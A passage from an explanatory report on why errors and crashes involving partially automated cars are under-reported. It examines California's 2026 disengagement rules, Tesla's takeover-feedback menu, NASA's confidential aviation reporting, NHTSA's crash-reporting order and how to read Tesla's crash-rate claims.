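Templeton shares Koopman's concern about counting disengagements. He wants companies to tell their drivers to disengage if anything seems at all scary, and he doesn't want the companies to suffer for it. He would use simulation to sort disengagements by what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened: a collision, a broken traffic rule, or nothing. He concedes that without audits it would be hard to make sure every company measured the same way.

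### California's rules in 2026

California has now dropped the count. The state adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, and companies must still begin testing with a safety driver, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that some of the rules took effect at once and others will follow in stages.

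The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. A takeover now counts only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, which the department defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, says companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles driven. According to Inside Global Tech, the exact duties depend on the permit type and whether the car needs a driver.

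The change removes the penalty for caution that worried Koopman and Templeton. A safety driver can take over at the first doubt, and the company does not have to report the takeover if nothing was wrong with the car. Carmakers also wanted the change, and the DMV describes the industry as collectively opposed to more disengagement reporting.

But the new definition may leave out errors that matter. The department says it follows SAE International's terms, and SAE does not count a lapse as a system failure if the limits of the design caused it. In Tempe, Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and it misjudged Herzberg because of how Uber had designed it. If the safety driver had braked in time, she would have prevented a death, but it is unclear whether California's rule would require a company to report such a takeover.

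The reports of hard braking may catch some of these cases. However, the department dropped a proposal that companies describe what caused each braking event, after deciding that this would take too much manual work. It can still ask about particular incidents if it knows about them.

Companies still benefit from reporting few system failures. A company that wants to change the terms of its driverless testing, for example to cover new roads or conditions, must submit a year's record of these failures with its application. Its own staff will usually be the first to decide whether a takeover followed a failure or was only a precaution.

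## Why car owners do not report system errors

A company that tests prototypes logs takeovers and pays staff to read the logs. When a car owner corrects an error, the manufacturer often has to rely on the owner to report it.

### Where an owner can report an error

| Channel | What it records | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the car | A category or voice note, probably with camera footage and driving data | Manufacturer |
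| Service complaint | The owner's description and any fault codes | Dealer, sometimes manufacturer |
| NHTSA's complaint form | The car's identification number, the date, any crash or injury, and the owner's account | Regulator, and the public once NHTSA has removed personal details |
| Public video | Whatever the owner filmed and chose to post | Anyone |

A dealer may find nothing to repair. If a car fails to react to a stalled van because it was designed that way, it has probably stored no fault code. NHTSA's complaint form works better for errors that drivers can feel and immediately blame on the car. In February 2022 the agency opened an investigation into sudden braking in an estimated 416,000 Teslas, after 354 complaints in nine months. That is fewer than one complaint per 1,000 cars, though nobody knows how many other owners had the problem and did not report it.

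Tesla has done the most to collect reports from inside the car. According to Teslarati, its beta testers could press a button to send the company a "snapshot", which Tesla watchers guessed was about ten seconds of driving footage. In 2023 Tesla began letting drivers record a voice message after they took over from the system. Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11* quotes the on-screen prompt, which described the message as "anonymous", and says that camera footage and driving data were presumably sent with it.

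In April 2026, Tesla began requiring drivers to give a reason when they take over from the system. No other large carmaker appears to do this. Ford, General Motors, BMW and Mercedes-Benz may record takeovers in customers' cars, but they publish little about it, and such records would not include the driver's reason.

### How errors drop out of the count

An error becomes a report only if the driver notices it, blames the system for it and bothers to tell someone:

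reports = errors × P(noticed) × P(blamed on the system) × P(reported)

Each probability applies to the errors that are left after the step before. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 1,000 errors. Drivers notice 70% of them, which leaves 700, and blame the system for 80% of those, which leaves 560. If they report 5% of these, the manufacturer receives 28 reports. (All of these figures are invented.)

A driver can notice something odd and still not know whose mistake it was. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* One driver's car had swerved so hard that it pulled the driver's arm off the armrest. The driver checked the saved video for a person or an animal in the road and found neither. Without the video, the driver might have thought the car had swerved to avoid something.

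The manufacturer sees only the final number, and very different situations can produce the same one:

| | Errors | Noticed | Blamed on the system | Reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 70% | 80% | 5% | 28 |
| Car makes half as many errors | 500 | 70% | 80% | 5% | 14 |
| Owners become half as willing to report | 1,000 | 70% | 80% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Half as many errors, and drivers notice half the share | 500 | 35% | 80% | 5% | 7 |

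Fourteen reports could mean that engineers have fixed half the errors or that owners have got tired of reporting. In the last row, the car makes half as many errors but seems four times better, and the number of errors that drivers fail to notice has risen from 300 to 325.

Estimating the number of errors from the number of reports is no more reliable. If the manufacturer knew what share of errors owners notice and what share of those they blame on the car, but knew only that owners report between 1% and 10% of the errors they notice and blame on the car, 28 reports could mean anywhere from 500 to 5,000 errors. Nobody has published a measurement of this reporting rate for partial automation. Researchers could measure it using the same recordings of ordinary drives that would reveal missed errors, if they also checked which errors the owners had reported.

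### A menu that drivers couldn't dismiss

Tesla tried to make drivers report why they took over. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that, starting with version 14.3.2 of the software, a menu stayed on the screen after each takeover until the driver picked a reason, such as "Navigation" or "Critical", or recorded a voice note. Drivers soon discovered that pressing the microphone button twice sent an empty note and cleared the screen. Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026) reports that Tesla had closed that shortcut by June, and anyone who tried it had to wait at least three seconds.

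In theory, the menu raises the share of takeovers that drivers explain to nearly 100%. It doesn't capture errors that drivers miss, because it appears only after a takeover. Several owners also complained that it distracts them just after they take over, when they most need to watch the road.

The answers weren't very good either. Some drivers told Electrek that they tapped any option to clear the screen. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners were annoyed enough to choose "Critical" every time. Even if only a minority of drivers do this, false labels can outnumber correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 takeovers are critical and one driver in ten presses "Critical" regardless, Tesla receives about 145 critical labels, only about a third of them correct.

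Even drivers' honest answers about why they took over need careful interpretation. Elon Musk said that parking problems were the most common reason. Nearly every trip ends with parking, so even a mild dislike of how the car parks would produce many takeovers, and Tesla would learn little from them about which errors are dangerous.

In April 2026, Tesla changed the driving software and the reporting rule in the same update, so comparing reports from before and after it runs into the problem in the table above. Tesla did so again that November, when version 15 reached early-access users. Tesla aims for this version to need 25 times fewer critical interventions, but it has also removed the menu, so the number of "Critical" taps in those cars would fall to zero even if the driving hadn't improved.

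Tesla can still count takeovers, and Teslarati's writer expects it to work out their causes from its own data. Its conclusions could easily be more accurate than a reason the driver taps at random. But nobody outside the company can check them, and the car's data won't always show what worried the driver.

### Reasons to keep quiet

No study has measured how much any of the following reasons reduces reporting. Some are based on what owners have said, and others only on what seems likely given their situation.

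Reporting takes effort, and the owner rarely hears whether it did any good. The evidence on whether reports lead to improvements comes from individual accounts, which differ. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, has sent Tesla feedback for years and has seen some of the situations he reported improve in later updates. One of the Tesla users Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed also thought the car's trouble with bike lanes was getting better as people reported it. Another saw no local improvement after a couple of updates, got angry and stopped using the system for a while. A driver who gives up like this sends no more reports, and a manufacturer could mistake the lack of reports for satisfaction.

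Owners may also be afraid to admit that they weren't paying attention. If the car drifted while the driver was reading a message, an honest report would include an admission that an insurer, the police or a court might later use. This reason is inferred, and it is hard to test because people who hide something from their insurer will probably hide it from a survey too. The interviews provide some slight evidence that fear matters, since people spoke quite freely when nothing depended on it. One interviewee, identified only by a number, recalled ignoring the car's reminders while listening to music or on a phone call until the car switched Autopilot off for the rest of the drive, which had happened about twice.

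The idea that owners don't report errors because they fear losing access to the software rests partly on inference and partly on testimony. Cars already suspend inattentive drivers' access, and an owner with several strikes might not want to draw more attention. The testimony comes from a 2021 Vice article, *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*, about early users who had signed an agreement not to talk to journalists. Of the eight Vice approached, three declined to speak on the record, four did not reply and one spoke anonymously. Most of those who declined said they were afraid of losing access to the beta, not of being sued.

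Only a handful of people refused to talk to a reporter, and that is different from refusing to tell Tesla about an error. But owners did change their behaviour to gain access. Within 48 hours of Tesla publishing its safety score, people were tweeting ways to raise it, including not braking for cyclists.

Loyalty and the wish to keep an audience mostly affect what the public sees. In September 2021 Galileo Russell, a YouTuber with early access, filmed his Tesla driving under the Seattle monorail. The car swerved into an unexpected right turn towards people on a crosswalk, and he braked and took the wheel. After critics spread the clip, he deleted the video. He told his viewers Tesla didn't want testers sharing every clip, and he would be "more selective" from then on. In the testers' agreement, Tesla had suggested that they "consider sharing fewer videos".

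Russell's account is testimonial, but the video did disappear, so this is the best-documented case of an error leaving the public record. The motive is harder to identify. Tesla chose the testers itself, and they seemed to be mainly investors, fan-club presidents and other enthusiasts. Most also posted referral links that earned them benefits such as free charging. Footage may also be missing for more innocent reasons. Another tester, Rafael Santoni, said he left out at least 90% of his testing because publishing it would be too much work. An anonymous tester reasonably argued that old clips mislead people because the software changes so fast.

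Some loyal owners do make errors public. Kim Paquette, who was using the same version as Russell, posted an 18-minute video in which she had to intervene several times a minute. Fans who want the system to succeed may also be more eager than most owners to report errors to Tesla privately.

The last reason is habit. A driver who corrects the same error every day stops thinking of it as an error. The interviews contain a lot of testimony that fits this. One driver's car tried to enter a bus lane on every commute, and the driver always cancelled the manoeuvre. Another knew a motorway bend where the map was wrong and always switched Autopilot off before it and on again afterwards, so the error never happened and the driver had nothing to report.

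Errors can also be too frequent to report. One interviewee's car needed a takeover every quarter of a mile. At 30 mph that is one every 30 seconds, so recording a 15-second voice note about each one would take up half the drive.

Some interviewees reported errors. One pressed the capture button after the car nearly turned left across two lanes of oncoming traffic, and a few others mentioned reporting mistakes. But the researchers asked why people switched the system off, not whether they reported errors, so the interviews can't show how often owners report them. The participants were also early adopters from online Tesla communities, and 30% were engineers, so ordinary owners probably report errors less often.

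### When drivers blame the car wrongly

Reports can also overstate the number of errors, because a driver may take over needlessly and then report a near miss. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of the takeovers they heard about may have been unnecessary. One interviewee grabbed the wheel to avoid a head-on collision but thought the car would probably have corrected itself. Because harmless moments vastly outnumber errors, even a low rate of false reports can inflate the count. If there were 20,000 harmless moments and drivers complained about one in every 1,000, that would add 20 false reports to the 28 true ones.

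After a crash, the driver has more reason to blame the car. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, missed a mandatory right turn and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving assistance system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Within days, a Tesla vice president posted that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash. Nobody independent had checked either account. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the driver faced a manslaughter charge by 2 July.

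The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report dated 15 July, partly supports both of them. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as he said, but data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

The Associated Press (2026) took this to suggest that the software was not to blame. That is the natural reading, though the NTSB has not determined a probable cause and says its information may change. A driver can also override the system without switching it off. Several Tesla users in the 2023 interviews described pressing the accelerator to hurry the car through a junction while it continued the manoeuvre. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't establish whether the software was still steering in Katy, or why the driver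 pressed the pedal.

A driver can be wrong about this without lying. In a 1989 study of cars that had supposedly accelerated by themselves, NHTSA concluded that most of the drivers had probably pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. It is unknown whether that happened in Katy. But someone who counted crashes from drivers' statements alone would have attributed the Katy crash to the system, and investigators had reason to doubt that only because they had the car's data.

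### How pilots report their own mistakes

Airlines had a similar problem with sharing reports of errors. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

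The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a written account of an unsafe event.
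2. Analysts read it, and may phone the person to ask for details.
3. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the sender, who keeps it as proof of having reported.
4. NASA alerts whoever can fix the problem, and adds the anonymous account to a public database.

FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will also usually waive the penalty for a person who reported the event within ten days, as long as the violation was not deliberate and the person has had a clean record for the previous five years.

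This directly addresses the fear of admitting a mistake, and the alerts show people that reporting achieves something. Tesla's "anonymous" voice message offers only part of this protection because it goes to the manufacturer, which may be the driver's opponent after a crash, much as the FAA was for pilots.

The protection that pilots get for reporting would be harder to offer car owners. A pilot gets it from a single federal agency, but a car owner worries about insurers, people who might sue and local prosecutors, and no road-safety agency can make promises on behalf of any of them. Legislators would have to protect the reports by law. Pilots are also trained to recognise an unsafe event, and many owners are not. There could also be far more reports to handle. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives roughly 100,000 a year, and if each of Tesla's nearly half a million Full Self-Driving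 subscribers reported one error a month, that would make nearly six million a year.

Cars could attach video and driving data to each report, which would help analysts weed out false alarms, but the same recording could show that the driver was looking at a phone. An independent body would have to receive the data, remove whatever identifies the owner and keep the original from the manufacturer's lawyers. Safety drivers, who withhold reports partly because they fear for their jobs, are more like pilots, so a reporting scheme for them would probably be easier to start.

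Confidential reporting would still not produce an error rate. NASA warns users of its database not to infer how often a problem occurs from the number of reports, because people choose whether to report. Confidential reports are much better for finding particular hazards, because one good account can be enough. A single report from the United crew, passed on to every airline, might have saved the TWA flight.

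## Why official crash records are incomplete

Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report the more serious crashes that result from system errors to NHTSA. The resulting database is incomplete because it depends on what each company finds out about its own cars, and some find out far more than others. Crashes should still be easier to count than errors that drivers correct, because they leave wreckage, injuries and usually a police report.

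### Which crashes count

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a manufacturer must report a crash on a public American road if a Level 2 system was on at any time from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash was over, and if the crash had at least one of these results:

- someone died
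- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag went off in any of the vehicles

The 30-second rule keeps a company from leaving out a crash because the automation switched off just before impact, as it did in Tempe. A car at 70 mph covers about 940 metres in that time, so the rule also includes crashes that had nothing to do with the automation. For example, a driver might switch the system off at an exit and hit someone 20 seconds later. The system even counts as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and it didn't turn on. An entry in the database doesn't mean the automation caused the crash.

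Errors that the driver corrects never enter the crash database, however often they happen. If one system makes 100 dangerous errors and its drivers catch 99 of them, while another makes a single error that its driver misses, each has one crash on record.

The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, relaxed the rules. Companies now have five days to report any of these crashes after learning of it, instead of one day for the most serious. For Level 2 cars, a crash no longer counts if a vehicle needed towing but none of the four results above occurred. Such a crash still counts for Levels 3 to 5. (The NTSB's 2026 report still lists towing as a criterion for Level 2, but the order's text limits it to the higher levels.) A fall in reports after that date could therefore come partly from the narrower rule. NHTSA said it aimed to keep the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary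 burdens. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order.

Under its own terms, the order lasts three years from its issue on 24 April 2025. An article on Mondaq gave an expiry date of April 2026, three years after the second amendment. The article was therefore probably written before the third amendment. It also reported that NHTSA planned to propose a rule to make the order permanent.

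### Tesla's 2,439 reports

The NTSB counted the reports that manufacturers filed on Level 2 cars between July 2021 and December 2025:

| Manufacturer | Reports |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| Two others | 99 and 60 |
| Eight others | 10 to 31 each |
| Nine others | Fewer than 10 each |

Tesla filed about 85% of the reports, but that share may partly reflect how the company learns of crashes, not just how often its cars crash. The NTSB found that about 74% of all the reports, and 83% of Tesla's, came from telematics, the data that a car sends to its manufacturer over a wireless connection. Tesla accounted for 95% of the telematics reports.

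These percentages allow a rough calculation. If Tesla's 2,439 reports are 85% of the total, there were about 2,870 altogether and the other manufacturers filed about 430. Telematics produced roughly 2,020 of Tesla's reports but only about 100 of theirs. Without those, Tesla has about 415 reports and the others have about 330, and Tesla's share drops from 85% to 56%. (This goes too far in one respect, because Tesla would have heard about some of its telematics crashes anyway, from drivers or the police.)

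A difference in detection alone can produce a large gap in reported crashes. If two companies each had 1,000 reportable crashes, and one detected 90% of them and the other 5%, the first would file 900 reports and the second 50.

Tesla could also have more crashes, either because its owners use the automation more or because the system is worse. The NTSB accepted that differences in sensors and performance might contribute, but thought the gap was too large for that to be the only cause. Partial automation is common in other makes too. A study that excluded Tesla found lane centring on 54% of model-year 2023 vehicles from nine large manufacturers. But owners don't always use the feature, so a fair comparison would need the miles that each company's customers drive with the automation on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles. NHTSA never did, so nobody can tell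 from the database whether Tesla's system crashes more or less often per mile than Ford's.

### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, when its staff saw a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, because NTSB investigators asked about it. The police had been unable to get information about the system themselves.

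Both cars could transmit data, but Ford had not designed its telematics to detect reportable crashes, and the cars did not signal to Ford that an airbag had gone off. They also had 911 Assist, which calls the emergency services through the driver's phone after a crash. In San Antonio it made no call, probably because the driver had never switched it on. In Philadelphia it worked, but the crash data sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

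Ford filed 35 reports in the period the NTSB studied. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16, and the source of another 11 is unknown. Only two list telematics as a source. One of those involved a pickup truck in a test of developmental software, and in the other, the driver reported the crash, according to the report's description. So there is no clear case in which telematics alerted Ford to a crash in a customer's car.

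The Star's *Musk backed a boast of zero 'self-driving' Tesla crashes* (2022) explained that carmakers without over-the-air software rely on the public, drivers and service centres to tell them about crashes. A driver killed in a crash can't report it, and one who was looking at a phone may prefer not to mention the automation. The service centre may have no way of knowing that the automation was on.

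### Less data, less to report

Under the order, even a news story, a lawsuit or an unverified complaint counts as notice of a crash, and the company then has five days to report it. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But the order does not require companies to equip their cars to detect crashes. A manufacturer that leaves airbag signals out of its telematics can therefore rank near the bottom for reported crashes without breaking any rule. Adding the signal would give it more crashes to report and more deadlines to meet, and would make its total look worse.

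This is an inference from how the order works, and it doesn't show that any company limited its data for this reason. The NTSB reported no evidence that Ford did. Ford set up its telematics programmes for other purposes, and it told NHTSA about both fatal crashes once it knew of them. It also searches complaints, news and social media for crashes, and at least 92% of the incidents it considers come through its insurance-service company. Cost or customers' privacy could explain limited data just as well.

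NHTSA has warned users of its crash database since 2022 that cars vary in how well they record and transmit crash data, and that the totals don't account for how many cars each company has on the road or how far they travel. It therefore doesn't claim that the totals rank manufacturers by safety. The NTSB objects that NHTSA also relies on the database to look for defects, which it can't do properly if many crashes are missing.

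### What the car records

Even when everyone knows about a crash, it may be hard to establish that the automation was on. Investigators of the two Ford crashes needed Ford's help to get the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitor. Without that help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have told whether BlueCruise was in use.

The cars' own data also had gaps. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine why the recording was missing. In Philadelphia, the module worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds of data.

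Most cars also carry an event data recorder, a device that stores measurements such as speed from just before a crash. American and European rules for it differ, according to the NTSB:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must a new car have a recorder? | No, but about 99.5% of model-year 2021 cars had one | Yes, for new models since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024 |
| Time recorded before a crash | 5 seconds, rising to 20 under a 2024 amendment | 30 seconds |
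| Must it record driver assistance? | No | Yes, the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems |
| Must the car alert emergency services? | No | Yes, since 2018 |

The European rule covers automatic steering and adaptive cruise control, so an investigator should be able to tell whether both were on, even though the rule doesn't mention partial automation by name. However, a recorder is useful only if someone knows there was a crash and reads the data.

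NHTSA had planned to consider adding automation data to the American rule, but it dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB asked for more in its letters of April 2026. Besides the changes to driver monitoring, automatic braking and speeding described earlier, it recommended that:

- NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of any crash that the order covers
- NHTSA require their recorders to store whether the automation was available and on, whether the car had refused to switch it on, what alerts the driver received and any system faults
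- the Department of Transportation issue guidelines on how to build these systems, including maximum speeds that suit what each one can do

The notification requirement would do the most to make manufacturers' crash totals comparable. Every company would have to receive the same signals, so none could report fewer crashes by not looking for them. But neither change would record the errors that drivers correct.

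### Federal investigations of Tesla

Tesla's telematics are the best in the database, but NHTSA concluded in April 2024, when it closed its first large investigation of Autopilot, that Tesla did not know about every crash, even among severe ones. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Tesla also mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar explosive restraint fired, and NHTSA found that airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Hitting a pedestrian may not set off a car's airbags, so Tesla could miss a crash that it would have to report.

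Some crash reports have also been late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported some crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Two further investigations concern how Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drives. NHTSA opened one in October 2024, after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and in March 2026 moved it to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one fatal and two with injuries, and was examining six more. In several, the car lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

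The other case began in October 2025, after reports of Teslas running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road, and covers 2.9 million cars. Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that NHTSA was looking at 62 complaints by December, compared with 58 reported incidents when it began. In January 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February to answer its questions. Many drivers who had accidents told regulators that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Both statements can be true, because a Level 2 driver has to catch errors even when the car gives no warning.

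The public sees less information about these crashes than NHTSA does. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of what happened. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the median of Route 55 and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged, but the published record is partly redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more crashes in federal filings that were also redacted. Without the confidential parts, a reader can't tell which of Tesla's two systems was on, whether it made a mistake, or whether the driver had already overridden it.

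### How to read Tesla's crash rate

Tesla's own statistics are much more favourable. Cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States and Canada had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one every 699,000 miles, which would make the supervised cars 7.6 times as safe. Elon Musk and other Tesla leaders have cited statistics suggesting the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers, according to a Reuters examination republished by Carrier Management (2026). But in July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, claimed only twice as many miles between collisions as in manual driving, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across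 12B Miles*.

Chance can't account for the difference between two times and ten times, because with 830 collisions it would move the rate by only about 7% in either direction. The difference depends on which collisions and miles are counted in the rate, and whom Tesla compares the result with.

Tesla calls a collision major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, so the comparison group has to meet the same standard. If airbags deploy in 18% of police-recorded crashes, counting only airbag crashes for one group and all police-recorded crashes for another would make their crash rates differ by a factor of 5.6 even if the groups were equally safe. Tesla also attributes a collision to the system only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If the car gets into trouble and the driver takes over, then hits something eight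 seconds later, the crash is included in NHTSA's database but not in Tesla's figure for the system.

Crash rates per mile depend on where the miles are driven. For example, people might crash once every four million miles on motorways and once every million in cities, with or without automation. If 90% of the automated miles but only 30% of the manual ones are on motorways, the automated cars will crash once every 3.1 million miles and the manual ones once every 1.3 million, so a system with no effect on safety would seem more than twice as safe as manual driving. Tesla's European application avoids this error by separating types of road, but it doesn't account for weather or traffic.

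The average American car is older than the average Tesla and less likely to brake for a hazard by itself. Manually driven Teslas with the same safety features are a much better comparison, so Elluswamy's smaller claim, which uses manual driving as its baseline, is more believable.

Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* (2026) says the Reuters investigation found that Tesla had inflated its statistics by a factor of three. If that factor applies to the comparison with the average driver, the advantage falls from 7.6 to about 2.5, close to Elluswamy's figure. Reuters interviewed 11 traffic-safety researchers, a former engineer on the system and nine people who used to label its training data. The labellers said they did not trust the technology to drive them. This is weaker evidence than the criticism of the statistics, because people who review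 difficult driving for a living may see far more errors than an ordinary owner.

After the investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued in a letter to NHTSA dated 16 June 2026 that Tesla appeared to have used misleading and incomplete statistics that could affect how drivers use the system, and that the affair exposed dangerous gaps in NHTSA's own data. The letter adds political pressure, but it relies on Reuters for its facts and so does not independently confirm them.

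Tesla maintains that its system makes driving safer when properly supervised. Even a twofold improvement over its own manually driven cars would be a large benefit. To verify such an improvement, outside researchers would need collisions and miles driven broken down by road, weather, time of day and driver, but Elluswamy did not publish the data behind his claim.
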